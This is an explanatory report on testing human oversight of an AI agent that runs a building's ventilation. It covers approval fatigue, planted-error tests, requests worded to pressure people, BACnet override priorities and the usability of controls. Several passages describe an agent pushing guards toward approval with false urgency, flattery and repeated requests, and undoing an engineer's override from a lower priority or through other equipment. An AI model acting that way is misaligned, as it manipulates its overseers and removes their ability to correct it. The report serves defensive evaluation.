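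Dissanayake's programmers reacted to failure differently. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the drop could be much smaller than it looks. The programmers had to use the agent, whereas people in the forecasting experiments could drop the model. The tower has staff in both positions. The guard has to use the agent and may be alert for only an hour after it errs, while the engineer, who is allowed to switch off a function, may do so for good.

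### Excessive distrust or good judgement?

Rejecting a poor agent is sensible. Suppose each right proposal saves the engineer 10 minutes and each wrong one that gets through wastes an hour. Over the 40 proposals above, the right ones save 320 minutes, and the wrong ones waste 480 if nobody catches them. An engineer who can't spot the errors should switch the agent off. If the engineer catches half of them, refuses nothing that was right and spends a minute checking each proposal, the agent saves 40 minutes overall (320 − 240 − 40), so switching it off would lose a little time. The evaluator should do this calculation with the building's own figures, taken from shadow mode and the repair records, before calling anyone distrustful.

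Testers can also learn from which proposals people reject. Suppose the agent relies on a third-floor sensor that reads two degrees high. An engineer who rejects proposals only for that floor has noticed a real fault, but one who rejects proposals for every floor because of that sensor is also rejecting good advice.

An experiment can show whether seeing the agent make a mistake makes engineers more vigilant or only less trusting. Half the engineers see the agent make an obvious mistake in the first ten minutes, and the other half don't. Both groups then review the same series of proposals, most of them correct. If the first group is still rejecting many more correct proposals than the second an hour later, without catching more wrong ones, the mistake has made them distrust the agent without making them more vigilant. The evaluator can then test whether they accept more correct proposals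 after a short explanation of what went wrong and how often the agent errs.

### Planting errors of different difficulty

The evaluator needs to plant errors that vary in difficulty, because everyone will catch them all and the agent will pass if every error is absurd, and everyone will fail if the errors are impossible to find. Each error must leave some evidence that the operator can find within the time limit.

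| Difficulty | Wrong proposal | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Heat an office to 31 °C | The number itself |
| Medium | Switch the clinic to recirculated air at 6 p.m. | Bookings until 7 p.m., on another screen |
| Hard | Slow the clinic's fan because the room is cool | A second sensor in the room, which shows that the first has drifted |

Guessing how hard an error is to find isn't enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of participants who resolved a silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, a spread that Dissanayake and colleagues hadn't anticipated in their pilot. The evaluator can show the proposals to a few engineers and guards who won't be in the test, and tell them that some are wrong. If they still can't find an error, using it would test the display more than reliance on the agent. The error may still be worth reporting as one that no human check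 would stop.

An obvious error can put people on their guard for the next one, so each participant should get the errors in a different random order, with several correct proposals between one error and the next.

The test's error rate is harder to get right. One in five of the 40 proposals above was wrong, while the agent that asks about the clinic's air every evening is wrong one time in 30. This matters because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images like those from a baggage scanner, and people missed far more of the tools when few images contained one. Fading attention is only one reason for this.

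If half the proposals are wrong, a guard with a d′ of 1 who tries to be right as often as possible will put the line where it lets through 31% of the wrong ones. If one in five is wrong, the best line lets through 81% of them, because the guard's suspicions are now more often mistaken. At one in 30, it lets through 99.8%. The guard approves almost everything because approval is nearly always right, not out of carelessness. If the guard instead treats a wrong approval as 29 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the best line at one in 30 again lets through 31%. Real guards don't calculate like this, but a test with many wrong proposals will probably make them look better than they are.

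At a realistic rate of one error in 30, each person would have to review 240 proposals to see eight errors. It is more practical to give 20 guards 60 proposals each, two of them wrong, which yields 40 chances to catch an error. At 12 requests a shift, each guard would need five shifts. The evaluator learns how guards perform as a group but almost nothing about any one of them, which suits a test of the agent. An owner who has only one evening can still plant eight errors in 40 proposals, provided the report describes the catch rate as a best case.

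### Why asking about trust isn't enough

A questionnaire with items such as "I can rely on the agent" is much easier to run than a test with planted errors. It is a weak substitute even when people answer honestly, because they often don't know how much they rely on a machine. Students in Skitka's first experiment estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Their estimates suggested that they trusted it too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

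Professional pilots did something similar in a flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The researchers reminded them beforehand that there were five other signs of an engine fire besides the computer's warning, but virtually all of them shut down an engine on a false warning alone. In the questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a warning wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

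Memory is unreliable too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions tended to "remember" expected signs that hadn't been there. A guard may sincerely report having checked the clinic's bookings when the log shows nobody opened them.

Some of what people say about themselves does match their behaviour. Pilots in the same study who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, although the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their thoroughness higher on the silent defects they caught (4.14 out of 5) than on those they missed (3.49), even though their confidence hardly differed. These ratings were much more informative for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing different people, because some people give high ratings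 to everything. An evaluator could therefore ask each guard after every request, "How thoroughly did you check this one?" and look for requests where the rating falls below that guard's average.

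## Does the agent press people to approve its proposals?

A guard may check a request less thoroughly than usual because it is the fortieth that evening or because it comes with a countdown. The guard may then approve a bad proposal, so an evaluator has to test the agent's requests as well as the people who answer them.

Pressure can come from the number of requests, their layout, the time allowed or the wording:

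| Source | Example from the invented tower |
|---|---|
| Volume | The agent asks the engineer about every change to every fan |
| Layout | On the guard's phone, a green "Approve" button fills the bottom of the screen, while "Reject" is in a menu behind three dots |
| Time | The clinic's air will switch to recirculation in 60 seconds unless the guard objects |
| Wording | "Experienced operators approve this." The guard refuses, and the same request comes back five minutes later |

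The designer may not intend any of this. Asking about every change, for instance, looks like caution.

### 960 requests a day

Suppose the tower has ten air-handling units and the agent makes one decision about each every 15 minutes. That is 4 × 24 × 10 = 960 decisions a day. If every decision needs approval, a request arrives every 90 seconds on average.

Answering the agent's 960 proposals a day takes eight hours at 30 seconds each. It takes 32 hours at two minutes each, which leaves time to look at a second screen. An engineer with one hour to spare could check 30 proposals properly. If the agent is wrong one time in 30, it makes 32 wrong proposals a day, and the engineer's 30 checks would include about one of them.

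Nobody can do this job as designed, so people will either approve without reading or turn the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the first reaction approval fatigue: after many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude language models.)

### How people answer coding agents

No published measurements of approval requests in buildings seem to exist. The nearest evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and ask permission before they run commands or change files. Their users are in a better position than a night guard because they usually chose the tool, understand the work, and can often restore a damaged file.

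*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting a home directory or leaking a password. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user received an uninformative request. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. A building agent could similarly ask a guard to approve "schedule update 14" without mentioning that the update locks the side door at eight.

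These figures count causes only among cases that went wrong, and most of those cases come from websites where users report faults. Nobody counted the sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so the 80 reports can't show how risky automatic approval is.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use such agents at work and surveyed 115 about how they handle requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people don't always notice or admit this. However, 77% said they look more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If guards behave the same way, they may skim requests about office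 temperatures but still read those about doors, provided the two look different on the screen.

The best measurement of what people do when an agent asks for approval comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. In August, the company replaced most approval requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated check by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the data behind that decision. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

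Real users may do better, since the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The decline is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to send the dangerous command, and the testers who had reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even taking the decline at face value, fatigue explains only a small part of the failures. Testers missed about 83% of the commands before they had seen many requests, so sending fewer requests would not have prevented those misses.

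Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study from February, reports that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent act without asking. Part of that shift may reflect preference, since the product at the time asked about every action by default and people had to learn to change the setting. The pattern still suggests that some users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they interrupt the right actions.

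### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that overseeing an agent makes people worse at oversight, a deeper problem than too many requests. Good oversight requires attention, knowledge of what the agent is doing and skill at the underlying work. An agent produces more text and more steps than a person can follow, and it asks for approval while that person is busy with something else. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. They also lose practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge said of earlier automation, which makes them worse at judging the next request.

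This position paper draws on many sources, including developers' own accounts of boredom and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of them is a months-long study of people who supervise agents in buildings.

The most serious objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users fits this objection. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks someone to authorise an action partway through a plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

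The objection is stronger for some staff than for others. A building engineer still repairs pumps and learns quickly of the agent's mistakes when a tenant complains, so adapting is at least possible. The guard goes home after approving recirculated air and may never hear that the clinic was full. People can't adjust their trust without learning how their decisions turned out, so an owner could help by telling guards each week which approved requests were wrong.

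Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without the agent. In the tower, the engineer could run the plant by hand for one morning a month. The six-month follow-up could test whether this preserves enough skill.

### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce the number of requests from 960 is to let the agent make small, reversible changes without approval, such as moving an office setpoint by one degree. The agent can also combine its proposals into one daily plan for each air-handling unit, so that the engineer gets ten requests instead of 960 and can see how the steps fit together.

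People may read plans more critically too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because a user may reject a sound plan just to change a detail, while most individual commands are harmless.

Standing rules are another option, but one experiment gives reason for caution. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another first wrote four rules, stating whether the assistant was allowed to spend money, send messages, delete things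 and read private information, always, never or only after asking. (A third group had an automated reviewer that handled some of the actions.)

The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 11 but didn't make people more careful. When a request for one of the seven unwanted actions appeared, people who had written rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that answered every request. The rules had filtered which requests people saw, so those rates aren't strictly comparable. Counting every unwanted action, including those the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% went ahead with rules and 40% without.

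People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They may also have felt that a rule was already protecting them, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment was a short online simulation, and Yan added people to the rules group after the original random assignment. In the tower, the facility manager would write the rules and the guard would answer the requests, so a manager who chooses "ask" to be safe passes the decision to someone who knows less about ventilation.

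Software can also check proposals before a person sees them. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and changes to the clinic's air would surely count.

### Buttons, countdowns and silence

The best-known experiments on layout tested the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, varied the pop-ups people saw while browsing. More people consented when the first page had no opt-out button, which meant that refusing took an extra step. Consent rates did not differ detectably between small banners and pop-ups that blocked the whole page.

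This is good evidence that people choose the easier button when they don't much care about the answer, but it doesn't show how operators behave. A website visitor wants to read an article and loses little by accepting, and neither choice is correct or incorrect. A guard has a duty to decide, which might make the layout matter less, but it might matter more when the guard is tired at three in the morning.

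Whatever the size of the effect, making the layout equal takes little work. "Approve" and "Reject" should be the same size and take the same number of taps. If rejecting requires a typed reason, so should approving. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission systems should distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. With only one "Reject" button, a guard can't tell the agent whether to drop the idea for tonight or to stop proposing recirculation whenever the clinic has evening sessions.

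A countdown adds pressure even when the guard has nothing else to do. If silence counts as approval, the agent can change the clinic's ventilation without permission, even though the owner required it to ask first.

What happens when nobody answers should depend on which mistake would be worse. If the agent proposes to shut off the clinic's fresh air and gets no reply, the air should stay on. If the agent finds the fresh air off while patients are inside, waiting is more dangerous, and the owner may prefer that the agent turn it on and then notify someone. In both cases, the agent should pass an unanswered request to the next person on the list.

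### Urgency, flattery and asking again

The agent's wording can pressure people to approve in several ways. "Act now" may be false if nothing will change for an hour. "Experienced operators approve this" makes refusing feel like admitting inexperience. "Rejecting will waste 40 kWh" is one-sided if the message omits how approving would affect anyone still in the clinic.

An agent can win approval by repeating a request, even without persuasive wording. Suppose a guard has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a request each time it appears. If the agent asks five times and the chances are independent, the probability that the guard approves at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real chances wouldn't be independent, and annoyance could raise or lower them. A refusal should therefore stand until some relevant fact has changed, and the next request should state what changed.

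An agent can come to use such wording without anyone planning it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who treat approvals as evidence of success when they retrain an agent may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. An owner should ask the vendor whether it uses approvals in training.

Language models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, including world championship debaters, even when the humans had prepared and stood to win £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Its advantage seems to have come from producing more information faster. After coaching,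 the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

The people in these experiments were deciding what to think or whether to donate, and the systems they talked to had been told to persuade them. They weren't doing a job in which they could check a second screen and see that the AI was wrong. We therefore can't infer from the preprint how often a building agent would talk an engineer into a mistake. The results do suggest testing what happens after the guard types "Why?" and receives four fluent paragraphs in two seconds. Limiting the length of the answer might reduce the pressure.

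### The same request, written two ways

Here is a pressing request for the clinic's air:

> URGENT: the clinic is wasting energy. Experienced operators approve this every evening. Approve now to avoid unnecessary costs. Switching automatically in 60 seconds.

A neutral version gives the effect, the uncertainty, the alternatives and what happens if nobody answers:

> Switch the clinic from fresh to recirculated air until 6 a.m.?
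>
> **Effect:** This would save about 40 kWh. Anyone still inside would get no fresh air.
>
> **Uncertainty:** The clinic normally closes at 6 p.m. The agent has no data on tonight's bookings or on who is inside. The clinic desk is at extension 204.
>
> **Alternatives:** Wait until 7:30 p.m., or leave fresh air on all night.
>
> **If nobody answers:** Fresh air stays on.

Below it are three buttons of equal size: "Approve", "Reject" and "Ask again at 7:30 p.m."

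The line on uncertainty probably helps the guard most, because it states which fact is missing and how to find it. It is also the hardest to write, because a language model can produce a plausible sentence about uncertainty for any proposal. The vendor should therefore base the line on a record of which data the agent had. If the same caveat appears under every request, guards will stop reading it.

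### Measuring the pressure

Anthropic treats the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but careful users would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were sound. The testers' experiment is much better evidence because the vendor knew the command was dangerous.

Approval time is more informative when the evaluator compares it with reading time. Adults read roughly four words a second, so the neutral request above, at 67 words, takes about 17 seconds. A guard who approves it in three seconds hasn't read it all. But someone who knows the format may need to read only the lines that differ from yesterday's, so the evaluator should set the minimum reading time by timing a few guards who have to answer a question about the request afterwards. The evaluator should also report the share of approvals below that minimum rather than the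 average time, because one slow approval can raise the average well above the minimum even when the rest are rushed. For example, nine approvals in two seconds each and one in five minutes average 32 seconds.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend longer on more complex requests and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. In the tower, guards should open the clinic's screen more often before changing its air than before dimming a corridor. If they treat both requests the same way, they have probably stopped distinguishing between them.

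Edits and rejections suggest that people are thinking about the proposals. An engineer who changes "until 6 a.m." to "from 7:30 p.m." has understood the proposal. If nobody makes edits, the design may be the reason, because people can't edit a request that offers only "Approve" and "Reject". If edits and rejections decline over several months, the agent may have improved, or people may have given up correcting it.

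The evaluator can test for this by adding harmless wrong proposals to ordinary work and tracking the share that people accept each week. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on agents in banks, proposes this kind of check, with the system intercepting the wrong action before it takes effect. In a building, the agent could ask to pre-cool a meeting room for an event that the calendar shows as cancelled. If guards accept 20% of such proposals in the first fortnight and 60% in the tenth week, their checking has deteriorated, whatever the overall approval rate. Before the test starts, the guards should agree to it, as with any planted error, and the evaluator should prove that the interception works.

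If the approval log shows reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues would also no longer let the owner classify the system as one in which a person approves each action, however it is configured. So if the tower's guards approve nearly everything in two seconds, the owner should judge the agent as though it acted alone, and it should have the permission only if it is safe enough to do so. Hsu and colleagues give no threshold for "reflexive" in the draft and don't report having tried the method.

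None of these measures shows whether the request caused the approval. To test that, the evaluator changes only the wording or only the layout. Suppose 40 guards each see two wrong proposals of similar difficulty, one in pressing words and one in neutral words. Half the guards see the first proposal in pressing words, and the other half see the second that way. Both versions of a proposal must contain the same facts, so the two messages above would not qualify, because only one mentions the missing bookings. If 12 guards approve only the pressing version and 2 approve only the neutral one, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time if the wording had no effect, compared with nearly half the time for a split of 5 to 2.

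The evaluator should run the same comparison on correct proposals, as when testing explanations, because pressuring language may make guards approve more proposals whether or not they are correct.

This monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and it stops working once people change their behaviour because of it. Guards who learn that the owner tracks fast approvals will wait 17 seconds and then approve anyway. Reports should give only group results, for the same reasons as in any other test of the agent.

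### What neutral requests cost, and when to be urgent

The pressing request has 23 words and takes about six seconds to read. The neutral one takes about 11 seconds longer, which adds about two minutes for a guard with 12 requests a shift and almost three hours at 960 requests a day, so neutral wording is practical only if the agent asks rarely. Phoning the clinic takes longer than reading either version, and a busy guard may resent having to call. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may like a system less when it reduces their over-reliance, so people could rate the worse request higher in a satisfaction survey.

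A vendor could fairly object that some situations are urgent and that a calm list of alternatives would waste time. When the clinic's fan stops at 3 a.m., the guard needs to know at once and has about ten minutes to act. The message should then be short and loud: "Clinic fan stopped at 3:00. Air unsafe from about 3:10. Call the engineer now." This is urgent because the air is getting worse, which the guard can confirm from the airflow reading. In the pressing request, by contrast, the software set the 60-second deadline, and missing it would not have affected the building.

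Evaluators can test for that difference by taking a month of requests marked "urgent" and asking the engineer what would have gone wrong in the building if each answer had come an hour later. If the engineer can name a problem for only 2 of 40 requests, guards have good reason to stop hurrying, and they may not hurry for the fan either.

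## Can the people who need to override the agent do so?

A guard who notices that the agent has made a mistaken change still has to reverse it. Honeywell tells customers that operators can override its agents at any time, and other vendors make similar promises. Whether they can depends partly on a number an installer entered into the system, and partly on whether the guard can find and use the right control.

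### Which command wins

Many building automation systems use BACnet, a standard protocol that lets equipment from different makers communicate. Several people and programs may send commands to the same fan or setpoint. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician. To handle competing commands, the controller keeps 16 numbered slots for each fan or setpoint they share. Each command writes a value into one slot, and the controller uses the value in the lowest-numbered filled slot.

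To release a command, the sender writes an empty value, NULL, into the same slot, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains. The next filled slot then takes effect. If all 16 are empty, the controller uses a stored default.

According to the table reproduced in Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?*, the BACnet standard assigns some of the slots. Slot 1 is for manual life-safety commands, 2 for automatic life safety, 5 for critical equipment control, 6 for minimum on and off times, and 8 for a manual operator. The rest, including 7 and 12, are "available", and the developer usually decides who gets them.

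Suppose the agent in the invented tower writes 24 °C into slot 12 for an office, and the engineer writes 21 °C into slot 8. The controller holds 21 °C. When the engineer releases the command, 24 °C applies again. But if an installer has set the agent up to write into slot 7, the engineer's command changes nothing:

| | Agent at 12 | Agent at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 7 | Empty | 24 °C |
| Slot 8 (engineer) | 21 °C | 21 °C |
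| Slot 12 | 24 °C | Empty |
| Setpoint the controller holds | 21 °C | 24 °C |

The standard's table doesn't rule out the second arrangement. Manufacturers also differ in how they use slot 7. Beckhoff's *Priority controller* reserves it for a person at the control cabinet, while Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) uses it for a delay on heavy equipment. Under Beckhoff's scheme, an agent using slot 7 would outrank the engineer at the screen and compete with a technician at the cabinet.

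The engineer's failed command also stays in slot 8. If the agent releases slot 7 three weeks later, that command takes effect and the office cools to 21 °C, but nobody remembers why.

Some commands should override the engineer's, such as frost protection at priority 5, which keeps pipes from freezing, and a minimum running time at priority 6, which stops a compressor from switching on and off too quickly. The engineer needs to see which command is in effect and why. *Controlling BACnet priority levels*, a help page for one operator's screen, describes an icon that turns orange when somebody has entered a value at priority 8 or higher. The icon would be orange in both columns of the table above, so the engineer would have to open a menu to find out whether the override had worked.

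### How an agent can undo an override from a lower priority

Giving the agent slot 12 solves only part of the problem. According to Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, some points have no priority slots, and each new value written to them replaces the old one. If the office setpoint is one of these points and the agent rewrites it every 15 minutes, the engineer's 21 °C lasts 15 minutes at most.

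The agent might also use an operator's account. On Siemens' system, users can command or release any priority that their privileges cover, so an agent with the engineer's privileges could overwrite or empty slot 8. The facility manager's override could also fail if a phone app sends it without a priority number. BACnet puts such commands in slot 16, the lowest priority, so the agent's command would take precedence.

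The hardest case to spot is when the agent counteracts an override through a different piece of equipment. For example, the engineer fixes the office setpoint at 21 °C, and the agent leaves that setting alone but switches off a chiller to save energy. The screen shows the 21 °C setpoint and the override is still in slot 8, but the office stays at 24 °C.

An evaluator can look for all of these faults before recruiting anyone. On a simulator, or in a part of the building where a mistake would do no harm, the evaluator overrides each type of point the agent may change, from every screen and app that staff use. The test should run through several of the agent's decisions, a change of schedule and a restart of the agent. The evaluator then reads the slots and measures the temperature or airflow in the room.

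Chuan He, founder of a company that sells such agents, argues that on unusual days the system should support the building's staff rather than work against them. In Facilities Management Advisor's *5 Questions Facilities Managers Should Ask Before Trusting AI with HVAC Optimization*, he describes an agent that makes only limited changes within boundaries the staff have approved. An owner can write this into the contract by requiring that the agent have its own account, which can't write to slot 8 or any higher-priority slot.

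### Switches, wall controls and the firefighters' panel

Staff can also override the agent by hand. Many fans and pumps have a hand-off-auto switch on or near the equipment. In "hand", the motor runs regardless of what the software commands, and in "off" it stays stopped. It follows the controller only in "auto". The switch works even if the engineer's login doesn't, but the software may be unable to sense the switch's position. The agent might then keep sending "stop" to a fan that somebody has left in "hand", and record that the fan has stopped. A sensor that measures airflow or motor current would reveal the mistake.

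A wall control usually has less authority. Turning a thermostat may only send the controller a request for a different temperature, within limits the owner has set. *Controls for End Users* (Bordass, Leaman and Bunn, 2007) describes a better-than-average example from the 1980s, a timer for heaters in seminar rooms at York University. People could turn the heater off as well as on, a lamp showed that the override was active, and normal control returned after a set period.

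Firefighters need more authority than anybody else. The International Building Code, the model for most American building codes, requires a firefighters' panel where a building has mechanical smoke control. Once a firefighter has issued an on-off or open-close command from the panel, no automatic or manual command from elsewhere in the building may contradict it until the firefighter turns the panel's switch back to "auto".

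The evaluator can test the override by having a firefighter start a smoke fan from the panel while the agent and the engineer's screen both send it stop commands. The test is worth repeating with the fan's own hand-off-auto switch set to "off", since a switch wired close to the motor could block the panel's command regardless of what the code requires. A separate test covers how the building behaves when the network or the agent has failed.

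### Seven steps to a working override

"Can override" is too vague to score. An override works only if a person gets through several steps, and each can fail separately:

| Step | Measure | Example failure |
|---|---|---|
| Know that an override exists | Share of people who try to use it without being told about it | A new guard thinks only the vendor can change the agent's settings |
| Find it | Time from deciding to act to opening the right control | The guard searches the alarm list, but the control is under "Schedules" |
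| Be authorised | Share of legitimate attempts that the system accepts, on every shift | The agency guard's login can view the clinic's fan but not start it |
| Reach and operate it | Share who complete the command without help; time taken | The switch is in a locked plant room and the engineer has the key |
| See that it took effect | Share who can correctly say whether the equipment responded | The screen reads "command sent", but the damper is stuck |
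| Keep it in force | Time until somebody or something without the right to do so changes it | The agent restores 24 °C after 15 minutes |
| Release it | Share released on time; age of the oldest override | A fan held on for an event in March is still running in September |

If 90% of guards get through each of the first six steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, only 53% end up with a working override (0.9⁶). The evaluator should record each step separately, because a new label might fix failures at the second step but not at the third.

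To test the first step, the evaluator must not mention the override. "Use the override to restore fresh air" gives away the answer. The evaluator can instead say "The nurse says the air in the clinic feels stale" and let the guard decide what to do.

The fifth step is difficult because buildings respond slowly. Bordass and colleagues recommend an immediate sign, such as a click, that the control has registered the command, and a quick indication that the command is having the intended effect. In their example, a ventilation button has no indicator light, so unless the system reacts at once, people may press it repeatedly and switch the ventilation off when they wanted it on. If an office takes an hour to cool, the screen could show that the valve has opened and the supply air is getting colder.

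### How long an override should last

In one building that Bordass and colleagues mention, the system cancelled people's window overrides after 60 seconds. They see the right duration as a compromise, because an override that is too short frustrates people and one that is too long wastes energy. They suggest telling people how long an override will last, or restoring the normal state when everyone has left.

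How an override ends matters as much for safety as how long it lasts. Suppose the guard keeps the clinic's fresh air on for two hours for a vaccination session that lasts three. If the override expires without warning, the agent could recirculate the air while patients are inside. It would be safer for the system to prompt the guard before the two hours are up and leave the fresh air on if nobody answers.

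A forgotten override can waste energy, as at the site where energy use fell after a power cut cleared old overrides. Staff may also think the agent is controlling a fan when a command from March still controls it. The priority slots store values but not the reasons for them, so the screen should prompt for a reason and an end date, and the engineer should get a weekly list of everything still held at priority 8. Some overrides will need to stay in place for a long time, for instance until a part arrives for a valve, while others may reflect distrust of the agent.

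To test whether an engineer can release overrides safely, the evaluator can leave five old ones in a simulated plant, two of them still necessary, and ask the engineer to return the plant to normal. Clearing all five is a mistake, because one of the necessary overrides may be keeping a damaged pump switched off.

### What research on ordinary controls shows

Many people struggle to use even simple controls. *Usability of Residential Thermostats* (2011), by Alan Meier and colleagues, reports that interviews revealed widespread misunderstanding of how thermostats work. Online surveys found that a previous resident, a landlord or somebody else had chosen most of the thermostats. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* adds that many interviewees used a programmable thermostat as an on-off switch.

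Meier's team then timed about 30 people on five thermostats, without training them. According to Berkeley Lab's *Measuring the Usability of Programmable Thermostats*, some completed a task, such as setting the clock or programming a temperature, in 20 seconds, while others took minutes and some never managed it. The results also varied between models. *Facilitating energy savings through enhanced usability of thermostats* describes a score that combines the time taken with the share of people who finished. It needs both because an average time that leaves out people who gave up would make a bad thermostat look fast.

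None of the groups that Meier and colleagues studied represented the whole population, and home thermostats differ from operators' screens. A trained guard should do better. But a guard may use the override only once a year, on a screen somebody else chose, so the guard's situation is closer to the householders' than to an engineer's.

In offices, the control may also be in the wrong place. Bordass, Bromley and Leaman (1993), in *User and Occupant Controls in Office Buildings*, surveyed eleven buildings, where people rated their control over their surroundings at an average of 2.4 on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (full). Two of the buildings had problems that someone checking the drawings for individual controls would have missed. In one, each light had its own switch, but it was on a unit stowed out of reach under the desks. In the other, individual light switches ended up in one large group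 after the owner removed the partitions.

De la Barra and colleagues found similar results more recently in the Dutch experiment with lights and a window shade. The ease of reaching the controls was the strongest predictor of people's overall satisfaction, though its lead over ease of use was within the margin of error. The information on display was a much weaker predictor. Of 18 people who ranked these features, 14 put the position of the controls first. These are ratings, so they don't show how many people would find a switch in an emergency.

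Bordass and colleagues also concluded in 1993 that occupants seemed to care less about who or what corrected a problem than about how quickly it was fixed. Their surveys were small, and they called many of their findings hypotheses. If they are right, a resident who can phone the guard and get cooler air in five minutes may not need an override. But according to the 2007 guide, few buildings have enough staff to respond that fast, so the evaluator should time the phone route too, including at 3 a.m.

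### Reach, force and screens

In the United States, the 2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design set measurable limits for controls that people operate by hand:

- **Reach:** between 15 and 48 inches (38 and 122 cm) above the floor if nothing is in the way. If people have to reach forward over a counter 20 to 25 inches deep, the upper limit is 44 inches (112 cm).
- **Force:** no more than 5 pounds (22 newtons).
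- **Grip:** usable with one hand, without tight grasping, pinching or twisting of the wrist.

There must also be clear floor space for a wheelchair in front of the control. Testers can check most of this with a tape measure and a force gauge. A thermostat 60 inches up the wall fails, and so does a small round knob that people have to pinch and turn.

The standards exempt controls intended only for service or maintenance staff, and apply only in part to areas where employees work. The hand-off-auto switch on the clinic's fan may therefore be legal even if a guard who uses a wheelchair can't reach it. But patients still need someone to start the fan. If the owner's plan depends on that guard, the owner could move the switch, add a second control at the desk or name another person who can get there in time.

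The usual reference for screens is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard for websites and apps. Level AA, which laws most often adopt, requires a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, so a pale grey "Override" on white would fail. A screen reader must also be able to announce each control's name and state, such as "Clinic fresh air, off", and report a change without the user having to search for it.

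WCAG also requires that users be able to turn off, adjust or extend a time limit, with some exceptions, such as real-time events. If they can only extend it, they must get a warning and at least 20 seconds to do so with a simple action. The 60-second countdown in the pressing request for the clinic's air would fail unless the guard could extend it. No accessibility setting can extend the ten minutes after a fan stops, so the guard needs a faster way to act.

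WCAG requires only that software identify the language of its text, so that a screen reader pronounces it correctly. A screen in English can therefore meet the standard even if a guard who reads only Spanish can't use it. Meeting a standard may not be enough for touchscreens either. De la Barra and colleagues warn that they can exclude some users, and suggest combining them with physical buttons.

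### When 22,000 thermostats locked

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, adjusted the smart thermostats of about 22,000 customers, who couldn't change the setting back for several hours. Xcel was reducing demand after a coal-fired power unit in Pueblo failed unexpectedly while temperatures in the Denver area were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 °C). The customers belonged to AC Rewards, a programme that paid $100 for joining and $25 a year.

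Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's house and found a message saying an "energy emergency" had locked the temperature. It was set at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), he told Denver7 (*Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). On social media, other Xcel customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88 °F (31 °C).

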